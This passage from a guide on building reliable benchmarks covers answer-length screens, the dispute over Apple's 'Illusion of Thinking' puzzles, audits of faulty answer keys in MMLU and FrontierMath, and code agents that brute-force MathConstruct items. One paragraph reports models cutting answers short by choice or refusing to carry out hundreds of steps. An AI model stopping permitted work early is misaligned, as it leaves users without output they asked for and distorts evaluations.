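| 20 | 400 | 1,998 | 67% |
| 30 | 900 | 4,748 | 41% |

The answer crosses the limit at n = 28. Without the optional spaces, the matrix for n = 30 shrinks to 2,950 characters and passes the screen, although it has the same 900 entries. Counting entries would be steadier than counting characters, at least for matrices.

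One wrong entry is enough to fail this item. The columns of the matrix are values of quadratic polynomials, and a quadratic can't be zero at nine points and nonzero at a tenth, so changing any single off-diagonal entry raises the rank from 3 to 4. A model that gets one entry in a thousand wrong fails a tenth of its attempts at n = 10 and well over half at n = 30, even if its understanding of the problem is the same at both sizes. Robust accuracy increases these losses because it requires success on every variation.

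The error rate of 0.1% is only an illustration, and strong models may do much better. But copying errors can still matter when an answer passes the screen. MathConstruct's printed generator goes up to n = 20, where the answer is half the permitted length, and at this error rate a third of the attempts would still fail. To keep failures from copying errors below 1% at n = 20, a model would need to make fewer than about one error per 40,000 entries. The screen also measures only the reference answer, and a solver may find a correct answer that is longer.

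Truncation is less of a concern for answers of 4,000 characters. Most models in the evaluation could write up to 16,000 tokens (words or word fragments), and an answer of that length needs at most about a quarter of them.

### How accuracy changed with answer size

Balunović and colleagues tested the effect of size directly. They picked ten problems on which Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model from Google, did reasonably well, and made 24 variations of each, deliberately including trivially small and impractically large cases of the kind the benchmark leaves out. They measured size by the length of the reference answer in characters.

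The model solved nearly all of the trivial variations, and its accuracy fell as the answers got longer. A brute-force agent solved only very small variations. The model's accuracy was fairly steady across the benchmark's normal range of sizes, which supports the team's choice of range.

Balunović and colleagues attribute the decline to long responses and to arithmetic on large numbers. The experiment can't separate the two causes, because response length and the size of the numbers both grow with the parameters. They also compare the program that generates the reference answers, which was right every time, with a human contestant who has found the general solution. That comparison is generous to people, because a contestant who had to write 900 entries by hand would probably make a mistake somewhere too.

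The problems weren't a random sample, and the team tested only one reasoning model at all these sizes. A weaker model might lose accuracy within the normal range, while a stronger one might stay accurate well beyond it. A builder can repeat the experiment with little effort on any item that has parameters. If accuracy falls steeply between two sizes that need the same idea, the larger variation is probably measuring something other than the idea.

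### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published results that raised the same issue and drew far more attention. They tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, on four puzzles that can be made larger step by step. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size on each puzzle. Near that point, the models also began using fewer thinking tokens, although they had plenty left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models fail to develop generalizable reasoning beyond certain levels of complexity. Much of the debate that followed was about whether the puzzles had measured reasoning at all.

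The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of N disks of different sizes. The solver must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never placing a disk on a smaller one. This requires moving the top N − 1 disks out of the way, moving the largest disk, and then moving the others back on top of it. The shortest solution for N disks therefore takes twice as many moves as for N − 1, plus one, for a total of 2^N − 1. The models had to list every move. A simulator ran the list, and one illegal move meant failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which need 31 moves, but the models' accuracy collapsed at around eight, which need 255.

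In the river-crossing puzzle, N actors and their N agents have to cross in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat held two people for two or three pairs, and three people for larger groups. The models failed much sooner in this puzzle, often by the fourth move of an 11-move solution for three pairs.

The best-known reply was Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, quotes Lawsen's admission that it was meant as obvious satire. Gary Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed it as an error-ridden joke. Some of its objections were nevertheless correct, and each is worth assessing separately.

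**Answers too long to write.** Lawsen's first objection was that a list of moves may not fit into a model's output. An early version assumed that the models write out the full list again at every step of their reasoning, which would have put the limit at six or seven disks and neatly explained the collapse. Commenters pointed out that the models don't do this. Lawsen then recalculated with a single list, at about ten tokens per move:

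| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of a 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

A model with this limit could not solve the item with 13 or more disks, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes in a later version of their paper. But the limit can't explain failures at eight disks. Marcus had already raised this objection in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, while conceding that the team should have addressed the longest cases. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50.

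Lawsen's fallback argument was that models stop early by choice. In one replication on Twitter, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* reports a similar argument from critics, that models refuse to carry out hundreds of steps. This is the same ellipsis problem as in MathConstruct, and a parser that prompted the models for the missing moves would have shown which ones could supply them. Stopping by choice would explain lists that break off, but not an illegal move near the beginning.

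A rough calculation suggests that an accumulation of small errors explains part of the collapse. If a model gets 2% of its moves wrong, it makes its first error at about move 50 on average and completes a 255-move list only 0.6% of the time. That would look like a collapse even without a sudden loss of ability. But the same error rate would give 53% accuracy with five disks, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect, so its error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew. Shojaee and colleagues also found cases in which a model failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten, which doesn't fit a constant error rate either.

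They tested whether random sampling was one source of slips by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable next token. It collapsed at eight disks. With random sampling, it still solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. Randomness was therefore not the cause, though the test doesn't show how other kinds of errors accumulate.

With a boat for three people, the river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues included such cases and scored every response to them as a failure. Lawsen was right about this, and it is the most serious fault in the study's items. The given-answer check would have exposed it because there was no answer to supply. A short program could also have found it by searching every arrangement, since six pairs and a boat can be arranged on two banks in only 2¹³ = 8,192 ways.

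In the later version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases, describing them as a change in the "puzzle dynamics". They maintain that their finding stands because most models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable. This is a fair point about the models they tested, but a replication soon showed that it doesn't hold for all models of that year.

Lawsen also noticed that the prompt for another puzzle, which involves restacking blocks, asked for the minimum sequence of moves, while the grader accepted any valid sequence. Finding a shortest sequence is much harder, so a model that followed the instruction would have done extra work that could not raise its score. The prompt in the later version omits the word "minimum".

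Shojaee and colleagues gave the models a full recursive procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi, so the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy hardly changed, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This shows that these models weren't failing because they lacked a method. Shojaee and colleagues treat that as the more worrying result, since carrying out a known procedure ought to be easier than finding one.

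Critics replied that the models had already memorised the well-known Hanoi procedure, so supplying it added nothing. Shojaee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a less familiar puzzle, in which red and blue checkers swap sides, and again saw no improvement. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the procedure they supplied for the checkers tries each possible move in turn and backtracks from dead ends. A model that follows it still has to search, whereas the Hanoi procedure determines every move.

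### Retesting the puzzles

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times for each size. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position already reached. Each response was short, but the model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, beginning to struggle at four disks. In most trials, they made legal moves back and forth without finishing.

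This is good evidence that output length isn't the main cause of the failures at eight disks. It doesn't rule out accumulated errors, because success still requires all the pieces to be right. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) goes further by having models move one disk at a time through a program that blocks illegal moves. The paper argues that asking for the whole list may favour models that have memorised it. But the blocking also changes the item, because the model learns when a move is illegal, much as it would from verifier feedback.

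The river-crossing results were very different. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable cases, and the model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. The hardest cases had four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

With a boat for four, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Everyone stays with their own agent throughout, and each round trip moves one pair across. For 100 pairs this takes 98 round trips and a final crossing, or 197 moves, all following the same pattern. A boat for three can't carry two pairs, so the solver has to split pairs up and plan around the rule. This makes the five-pair puzzle much harder, even though it takes far fewer moves. Lawsen had made the same objection to measuring difficulty by the number of moves.

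After all the corrections, the failures from eight to 12 disks remain, and they are real failures to carry out a procedure, though the models are now more than a year old. A MathConstruct-style length screen would have flagged most of them. In the format that Shojaee and colleagues prescribed, each move takes about 11 characters, so the answer is about 2,800 characters long for eight disks and about 5,600 for nine. The builder would still have to decide whether writing out the answer is part of what the item should test.

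### When a long computation is the point

Answer length should sometimes be part of what a benchmark measures. Marcus argues that people built computers to do repetitive calculation without errors, and that a system that can't run a simple procedure reliably shouldn't be trusted with harder ones. If a benchmark is meant to support a claim about sustained execution, removing its long items would stop it from testing that ability.

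LongReasonArena does this without asking for long answers in every case. Ding and colleagues took programming problems from the website LeetCode and had models work out the result for a given input by reasoning, without running code. In one problem, the model has to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target and give their positions. The answer is always two numbers, but the search grows with the list. QwQ failed completely once the list had 1,000 numbers, and writing out such a short answer can't be the reason. It overlooked numbers it had already seen, or found the right pair and gave the wrong positions, rather than making arithmetic errors.

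Ding and colleagues set the difficulty by counting the lines the reference program executed. They estimate that each line takes at least ten tokens of reasoning, so Level 2 needs at least 100,000 tokens and Level 3 at least a million. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 84.2% on Level 1, 48.3% on Level 2 and 27.8% on Level 3. A higher reasoning effort setting raised its Level 3 score to 33.6%. Quadrupling the amount of text that a small model, Qwen3-8B, could handle at once made almost no difference, so a lack of space wasn't limiting that model.

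The scores also suggest that models don't execute the programs line by line. The median Level 3 item has about 150 times as many lines as the median Level 1 item. If GPT-5 had a constant chance of error per line, its 84.2% on Level 1 would imply practically zero on Level 3. Instead, accuracy fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of lines. GPT-5 must often have found a shorter route to the answer, or guessed it.

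Ding and colleagues knew that models could guess some answers. A model asked for all triplets that sum to zero, for example, can try a few and guess that there are none. They generated five Level 3 inputs for each problem and discarded the problem if either GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 solved all five. This removes the problems that are easiest to guess, but one that a model can guess four times out of five may remain. It also removes problems that either model can solve by working through the long reasoning, which lowers the scores of those two models. LongReasonArena provides stronger evidence that accuracy declines as the amount of work grows than that a model scoring 27.8% can sustain a million tokens of reasoning.

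Long execution is hard for people too. Seven computer science students got 75% of 20 Level 1 questions right. They could use computational tools but could not run code for the whole problem.

### Accepting a program as the answer

If the item is meant to test whether a model knows the method, the builder can ask for a program that produces the answer. Lawsen asked several models for a Lua function that prints the solution for 15 disks. They wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, while listing the moves would have taken more than 300,000. Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise figure, but the result is unsurprising because the program is the same length for any number of disks.

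The matrix item would also benefit from this. A function that returns (i − j)² for each position fits on one line. The builder can run it for n = 6, n = 20 and n = 200 and pass each result to the existing verifier, so one response can be tested at as many sizes as the builder likes. This removes copying errors and prevents a model from passing by finding one matrix that happens to work. Bercovich also considers a program that produces the answer more testable than the answer alone.

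Changing the form of the answer also changes what a pass means. Shojaee and colleagues refused to allow code because standard programs for their puzzles probably appear in the models' training data. Both they and Marcus compare allowing code to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. The objection is reasonable for the Tower of Hanoi, since a correct program may show only that the model has memorized one. It is weaker for problems whose solutions are less widely published. A program might also search for the answer instead of constructing it, but a time limit and large parameter values make that harder.

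A benchmark builder who can't decide whether to ask for a program or a list can ask for both. A model that writes a correct program but an incorrect list can produce the method but fails to carry it out, which neither score would show alone.

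## Finding wrong reference answers and flawed questions

If an item's reference answer is wrong, every good solver will be marked wrong, even if the formatting instructions are clear, the parser works and the answer is short. Suppose the task is to count the ways to cover a 2 × 50 board with dominoes, each of which fills two neighbouring squares. On a 2 × n board, either one vertical domino fills the last column or two horizontal ones fill the last two columns. Each count is therefore the sum of the two before it, which gives 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. The Fibonacci sequence follows the same rule but starts 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, so the answer for n columns is Fibonacci number n + 1. An author who forgets this shift will record the 50th Fibonacci number, 12,586,269,025, instead of the 51st, 20,365,011,074.

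The given-answer check would miss this error, and an 11-digit answer is far too short for the length screen to flag. To catch it, the builder needs a second answer that doesn't come from the author. A person or model can solve the item without seeing the reference answer, several models can agree on an answer, or a slow program can try every possibility. When the two answers differ, someone has to decide which is wrong.

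Sometimes the question itself is flawed. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), a review of the widely used multiple-choice benchmark MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), separates wrong answer keys from unclear questions and unclear options. Some unclear questions refer to a previous question that the solver can't see. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* adds grading faults as a separate category.

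### Solving the item again without the answer

The second solver should not see the reference answer, since someone who has seen it may look for a way to reach it. The benchmark FactoryBench uses this kind of blind re-solving. HyperLogic instead compares two independent encodings of a problem, which are translations of its wording into a form that a program can work with. Comparing encodings is good at exposing translation errors, such as a forgotten condition, because a program does the rest of the work. A blind solver can also make reasoning mistakes after the translation, so more of the disagreements will be false alarms.

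A disagreement between the solver and the reference answer is stronger evidence that the reference is wrong when the solver is more accurate. Suppose that 5% of the reference answers are wrong and that the solver's errors are unrelated to the errors in the reference answers. The table gives the share of disagreements in which the solver is right and the reference answer is wrong.

| Solver's accuracy | Disagreements in which the solver is right |
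|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 7% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 98% | 71% |

With a weak solver, a builder would have to read about a thousand disagreements to find one where the solver was right and the key was wrong. Wrong keys would be about as common among the disagreements as in the whole benchmark, so the solver wouldn't help find them. With a very strong solver, most disagreements point to a faulty key. Chandra and colleagues (2026) saw this in *TheoPhysEval*, a set of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. They credit OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 49 correct final answers, several of which had counted as wrong until it emerged that the model had found errors in the human solutions.

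The figures in the table are averages over a whole benchmark. A model that is right 98% of the time overall may be right much less often on the hardest items, so its disagreements on those items deserve less trust than the average suggests.

### A slow program as a second solver

Brute force can also help the builder check a reference answer. For the domino item, a program that tries every placement finds 1, 2, 3 and 5 coverings for boards with one to four columns. The formula behind the reference answer gives 1, 1, 2 and 3. They first differ on the 2 × 2 board, which two vertical or two horizontal dominoes can cover. The program can't list the 20 billion coverings of the full board, but the small boards are enough to show that the formula is off by one column.

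Whoever writes the program should work from the problem statement alone. A program based on the author's solution would repeat the author's misunderstanding. BenchEvolver therefore compares three things: the reference solution, a slow solver written only from the statement, and a reader of the statement. The third comparison makes a disagreement easier to trace:

| Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|
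| Only the reference solution differs | The reference solution |
| Only the slow solver differs | A bug in the slow solver |
| Only the reader differs | The reader's mistake, or wording that allows another reading |
| All three differ | Probably the statement |
| All three agree | None, unless all three share a misreading |

These are starting points for a person to investigate, since two sources can be wrong in the same way.

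Small cases can also mislead. If straight lines join every pair of n points on a circle, the largest number of regions they can create inside the circle is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points, which suggests that the number doubles each time. With six points it is 31. A builder who stopped the slow program at five points would have approved a wrong formula, so the program should run for as many sizes as time allows. Questions about medicine or economics usually have nothing to enumerate, so the builder has to rely on other solvers.

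### When all the models disagree with the key

Builders who already have responses from several models can look for questions on which the models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested this check on MMLU in a preprint of 1 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they ran four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions and found 69 on which all 12 models chose the same option and that option differed from the key.

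One of the 69 questions is what happens to US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when the country imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. The models correctly answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. When a household buys the system, consumption rises by its price and net exports fall by the same amount, so the two changes cancel.

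Yue and Vance found that the key was wrong in 63 of the 69 cases and left the other six unresolved, so the signal was right at least 91% of the time. The models' shared answer was correct in 61 cases. One of the remaining two questions had no fully correct option, and for the second the experts chose an option that neither the key nor the models had given. Replacing each disputed key with the models' answer would therefore have introduced new errors.

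MMLU-Redux, an earlier expert review, had already identified 34 of the 63 wrong keys, and the other 29 were new. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys in this set of questions, so unanimous disagreement missed 51 of them, or 60%. Including the 29 new ones, at least 114 of the 5,406 keys were wrong, and unanimous disagreement found 55% of those. It works well for choosing which questions to read first, but it misses too many wrong keys to show that the remaining questions are sound.

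The models in this test were strong, and the questions were old and fairly easy for them. Agreement between models is weaker evidence when the models are often wrong, because they tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) measured this for three models on MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases. When their answers were shuffled so that they were paired across different questions, the rate fell to 26–27%.

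Suppose three models each get 10% of four-option questions wrong. All three would agree on the same wrong option about once in 9,000 questions if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, and once in ten if they always made the same mistakes. Real models are somewhere in between. On MMStar, every readable model answer contradicted the key on 134 questions, or 8.9%, and the paper sensibly calls these "candidates".

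*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) goes further by stating that agreement among all seven of its runs warrants a review of the key but is not evidence of an error. That is too strong as a general rule, given what Yue and Vance found, but the paper's own examples justify caution. Its team checked three questions by hand in GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Only one had independent evidence that the key was wrong, while another was ambiguous and the third listed the same wrong option twice.

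### Reviewing the flags

*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) shows that manual review can rule out many flags. It draws its questions from Taiwanese examinations that sometimes reuse a question in a later year, and it searched 31,312 groups of duplicates for conflicting answer keys. The program flagged 27 groups, and a person then read every printing of those questions. Only two groups were real conflicts, in which the same self-contained question had different official answers in different years. In nine others, the keys were the same and only spaces or punctuation differed. In another, the examiners had rewritten the options and changed the key to match.

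Of the other 15 flags, 14 were for questions that depended on a figure missing from the extracted text, such as an electrocardiogram, and the two years had used different figures. The last was for a question that referred to a patient described elsewhere. None of these keys was wrong, but a model that sees only the text can't work out the answer. The program wasn't designed to find this fault, and a reviewer asked only whether the key is correct would miss it.

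A review of medical questions in *From Small to Large* (2026) tried to make the reviewers harder to persuade. An auditor, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, examined 612 questions:

- 445 on which the four leading models disagreed
- 107 that all 12 models in the study had missed
- 60 drawn at random from those that all 12 had solved

The team shuffled the groups together, and the auditor didn't know which group a question came from or what any model had answered. It chose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined every question the auditor flagged. A flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

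The auditor flagged 136 questions, and 125 of the flags were upheld. Of these, 60 were among the 445 questions on which the leading models disagreed. Four of the 60 questions had wrong keys, two had outdated keys, 15 had another equally defensible option, and 39 were ambiguous or flawed. Searching only for wrong keys would have missed most of the problems in this group.

Asking a second reviewer to argue for the key guards against an auditor that finds fault too easily, but it helps less when both reviewers misunderstand the question in the same way. The auditor also saw the key while choosing its answer, so it was not a blind solver. The team released the flagged questions and both sets of reasons for clinicians to review. Until clinicians have done so, the 125 flags that survived the second reviewer's challenge remain unconfirmed.

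Human experts don't settle every case either. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports an audit that disputed roughly 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. Scale AI, which helped create the benchmark, responded with its own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed about 18% of them. Neither figure is an exact error rate, because an expert who disagrees with the answer key may be wrong, and two experts may both be right if the question allows two answers.

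### The FrontierMath audit

FrontierMath is a benchmark of mathematics problems, most of which take an expert hours or days to solve. The research organisation Epoch AI created it with funding from OpenAI. Mathematicians write the problems, and a program checks the final answer, which is often a large integer that is hard to guess. The benchmark's history shows how far expert review can underestimate the number of errors.

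In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported at the benchmark's launch in November 2024 that expert mathematicians had reviewed each problem for correctness and ambiguity. Second reviews of a random sample found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. They compared this with the error rates of other major benchmarks and planned more reviews and larger rewards for reporting errors.

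By October 2025, Epoch AI was using such an estimate to interpret results. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (Epoch AI, 2025) gives the original estimate as 7%, covering fatally ambiguous statements and faults in the answer key or verification script. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems. Models had solved 57% of the private problems in the three lower difficulty tiers at least once, and Epoch AI guessed that repeated attempts would solve less than 70%. Allowing a cautious 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for current models.

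Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that more errors surfaced in January 2026, in two problems from Tier 4, the hardest group. One error was in the grader, so Epoch AI rescored its saved answers and found that five model configurations had solved the problem. The other was in the problem statement, so the models had worked on a different problem and their saved answers couldn't be rescored. Epoch AI corrected the wording and reran every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem.

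At the same time, Epoch AI corrected the statement of a public sample problem. Several models had given 281718171540, the right answer to the problem as written. GPT-4o, by contrast, had solved the intended version of MathConstruct's misprinted divisor problem. The writer of another FrontierMath sample, quoted in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, had heard that models came close to the right answer despite the faulty wording, apparently because they understood the intention from the context. Models therefore sometimes follow a mistaken statement and sometimes repair it, and when they repair it, the score doesn't reveal that the item was flawed.

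On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a systematic, AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid but waited for a thorough human review before releasing corrected scores. The notice doesn't name the models or explain how they examined the problems.

A month later, on 12 June, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of the problems:

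| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 |

Altogether, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. It removed 4% of the faulty problems in the lower tiers but 37% of those in Tier 4, most likely because a research-level problem based on a flawed argument is hard to fix, though Epoch AI doesn't give a reason. The changelog also doesn't sort the errors by type, so it isn't known how many were wrong answers, unclear statements or grader faults.

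The two headline figures can't be used to work out how many flags were correct, because the May figure counts flags for fatal errors, while the June figure may include smaller faults and errors that human reviewers found. The figures do show that the AI-assisted review had found a real problem and that the earlier estimates were several times too low.

Bad luck in sampling doesn't explain the gap. If a third of the problems had been faulty in 2024 and the second reviewers had caught every fault, they would have found at most one faulty problem in a random sample of 20 only 0.3% of the time. A share that low would be even less likely in a larger sample. Some problems were added to the benchmark later and may have been worse. But the reviewers probably missed most of the errors. That isn't surprising, because a single problem can take an expert days to solve from scratch, and it is much less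 work to read a solution and find it convincing.

Secrecy probably made the errors harder to find. Only 12 of the problems are public, which protects the rest from leaking into training data but also prevents outside mathematicians from checking them. Models were little help at first because in 2024 none could solve more than 2% of the problems. That puts them in the top row of the table of solver accuracy, where a disagreement with the key is almost no evidence that the key is wrong. Before the audit, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4.

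The corrections change what that record means. About 57% of the Tiers 1–3 problems needed no correction. If no model could pass a faulty problem, GPT-5.4 Pro had solved nearly nine-tenths of the sound ones. If it passed faulty and sound problems equally often, it had solved half of the sound ones. The true figure is probably between these, since the models' answers to misworded problems show that a fault doesn't always prevent a pass. The 2025 estimate of what was out of reach no longer works, because subtracting 42% instead of 10% from the 30% that models weren't expected to solve gives a negative number.

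As of 17 November 2026, the changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* listed no further corrections. The audit may have caught nearly everything, or nobody may have looked as hard since. In October, Epoch AI also began auditing other benchmarks in a project called Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief*.

MathConstruct's record looks much better. Its team dropped five problems in September 2025 and corrected the verifiers of five others, which together make up about 8% of the original items. The type of answer probably explains part of the difference. MathConstruct's verifiers test the constructed object itself, whereas a wrong integer can't be told from a right one until somebody solves the problem again.

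### Effects on scores and rankings

Correcting a benchmark nearly always raises scores, but it may not change which model ranks first. If a builder corrects only the reference answers where all the models agree on a different answer, every model gains the same number of points. In the study by Yue and Vance, adopting the 61 correct shared answers would raise all 12 models by 1.1 points. Only errors on which the models give different answers can change a ranking, and a check for unanimous disagreement can't find them.

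In the medical benchmark, removing all 125 flagged questions raised every model's score by two to three points. The order of the 12 models stayed the same, except that two versions of DeepSeek V4 that had been tied at 86.83% moved 0.31 points apart. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* compares two ways of getting an answer from a model. Removing 140 flagged questions had a similarly small effect there, widening the average gap between the two from 4.1 to 4.4 points.

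The result was very different for GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. Stanford AI Lab cites an error rate of up to 5% and reports that, among the models compared, DeepSeek-R1 moved from the third-lowest score to the second-highest after the revision. Leading models already scored above 90% on GSM8K, so only a few points separated them, and the faulty questions could easily affect their ranking more than real differences in ability. On a benchmark where scores range from 20% to 80%, the same error rate would rarely change the ranking.

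Small benchmarks are also vulnerable because each problem makes up a larger share of the score. Version 1 of FrontierMath's Tier 4 had 48 private problems, so each was worth about two percentage points. After the January corrections, GPT-5.2 Pro had credit for both repaired problems and GPT-5 Pro for only one. The errors had hidden a gap of about two points between these models. On the 5,406 MMLU questions that Yue and Vance used, a gap that size would require a difference of more than 110 questions.

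### Misreadings that solvers share

Every method in this section compares sources that are supposed to be independent, but those sources all work from the same wording, so an ambiguity can lead them to the same unintended reading. Suppose the domino item asks for the number of "different" coverings of a 2 × 3 board, and its author meant to count mirror images as one. The intended answer is then two, but most solvers would count three. A blind human solver, 12 models and a slow program could all agree on three without anyone having noticed the other reading. The reference answer would then look wrong even though it is correct for the question the author had in mind.

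Models can agree on a wrong answer even when the answer is a large number. When several models return the same 12-digit number, they almost certainly didn't guess it, but the number may be correct or the models may have all made the same mistake. On a multiple-choice question with four options, models can also agree by chance, but a shared misreading produces agreement just as easily in either format.

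A builder can test for this by writing a slow program for each plausible reading of the statement. If the reference answer matches one program and the models' answer matches another, the statement is ambiguous and needs another sentence. If the reference answer matches none of the programs, it is probably wrong. Stating whether reflections count separately and giving the answer for a 2 × 3 board as an example would be enough to fix the domino item.

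Errors are hardest to find when the question's author shares the misreading. The answer key, the models and the slow program then all agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. It was sensible for that audit to include the 60 medical questions that all 12 models had solved, because they could contain such errors. But the auditor was another language model and could have misread the same questions. A specialist who hasn't seen the answers is more likely to notice the error, especially if the benchmark's builder asks for a second way to interpret the question before asking for a solution.

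## Searching for brute-force solutions with a code agent

An item with a clear statement, a correct answer and a working verifier can still give credit for brute-force search instead of the skill it is meant to test. A program that can recognise a solution can also try candidates until one passes. MathConstruct's items are vulnerable to this because their statements list every property the object must have, which makes them easy to grade and, when there are few candidates, easy to solve by search.

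Balunović and colleagues built two code agents to look for items that could be solved by brute force, but they used only one agent's results to decide which items to remove or change.

### The two search agents

The *pure brute-force agent* writes a single program and is instructed not to optimize it. The program gets two minutes on one core of a desktop processor, with 1 GB of memory and no internet connection. The model can then only copy the output into the required format. It can't fix a bug or change its approach, a restriction meant to stop it from finding a cleverer method halfway through.

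The *inference agent* solves smaller versions of the problem by brute force, looks for a pattern, and applies it to the full-size version. It can write up to four programs, each with two minutes to run, and it sees the output or error message before writing the next.

The team ran both agents on the final version of the benchmark with two models that were already well behind the best models in 2025. The table shows average accuracy and robust accuracy, which counts an item only if the model solves every variation of it.

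| | GPT-4o, average | GPT-4o, robust | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 3.9% | 0.8% | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| Pure brute-force agent | 7.0% | 1.7% | 9.9% | 2.5% |
| Inference agent | 11.9% | 4.1% | 18.2% | 5.8% |

The robust scores correspond to between one and seven of the 121 items. All the scores date from after the team had repaired the items that a naive search could solve, so they don't measure how common the fault was originally. The team read the pure agent's correct solutions and found that most involved either real reasoning or luck.

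The team kept the items that only the inference agent could solve because it counted finding a pattern in small cases as reasoning. This seems right for a benchmark of constructions. Mathematicians routinely work through small cases, and a wrong guess about the pattern will normally fail when the verifier tests the full-size object. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored about 17% as an ordinary coding agent with unrestricted use of Python, close to its 18.2% as the inference agent. Removing every item solvable from small cases would therefore have excluded much of what models do with code.

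### Counting the candidates for the matrix problem

The matrix item needs no real search at n = 2 or n = 3, because the rank limit excludes nothing at those sizes and any matrix with a zero diagonal and positive entries elsewhere passes.

At n = 10 there are 90 off-diagonal entries. If the program tries only whole numbers from 1 to 9, there are 9⁹⁰ candidates, or about 10⁸⁶. At a million matrices per second, it would check 120 million in its two minutes, and checking them all would take more than 10⁷² years. The reference answer isn't among these candidates, because its entries, (i − j)², go up to 81. Extending the range to 81 squares the number of candidates, to about 10¹⁷².

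The size of the space doesn't settle the matter, because a search can stop at the first solution. What counts is how many candidates a program has to try before it finds one. Consider symmetric 4 × 4 matrices with zeros on the diagonal and whole numbers from 1 to 9 elsewhere. Six entries are free, so there are 9⁶ = 531,441 candidates. A 4 × 4 matrix has rank at most 3 exactly when its determinant is zero. If x = a₁₂a₃₄, y = a₁₃a₂₄ and z = a₁₄a₂₃, the determinant is

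x² + y² + z² − 2xy − 2yz − 2zx,

which is zero exactly when one of √x, √y and √z equals the sum of the other two. Counting the cases gives 2,310 solutions, or one candidate in 230. A program that guessed at random would find one almost immediately.

Larger matrices have more candidates to search, and solutions are rarer among them. Without the symmetry condition, limiting the rank to 3 imposes (n − 3)² independent equations on the entries, which is one equation at n = 4 and 49 at n = 10.

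The 4 × 4 case also shows why small cases don't always help the inference agent. Of the 2,310 solutions, only 12 consist of the squared differences between four numbers. An agent that stopped at the first solution would most likely see a matrix with no visible pattern.

### Pruning the search

A program can also prune the search by skipping candidates that cannot lead to a solution. For the matrix item, pruning can cut the search from 10⁸⁶ cases to fewer than a thousand.

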